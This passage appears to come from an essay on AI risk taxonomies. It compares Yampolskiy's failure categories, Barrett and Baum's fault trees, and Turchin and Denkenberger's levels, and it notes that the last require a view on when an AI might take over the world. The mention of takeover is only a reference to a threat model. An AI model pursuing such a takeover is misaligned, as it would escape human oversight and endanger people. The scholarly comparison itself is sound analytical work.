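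An origin outside the community may have helped Yampolskiy's categories reach people who had no interest in superintelligence, though it was not enough by itself, since Barrett and Baum's fault trees also came from engineering. Using Turchin and Denkenberger's levels requires an opinion on when an AI might take over the world, but a company can ask whether a fault was deliberate, and whether it arose before or after release, without one.
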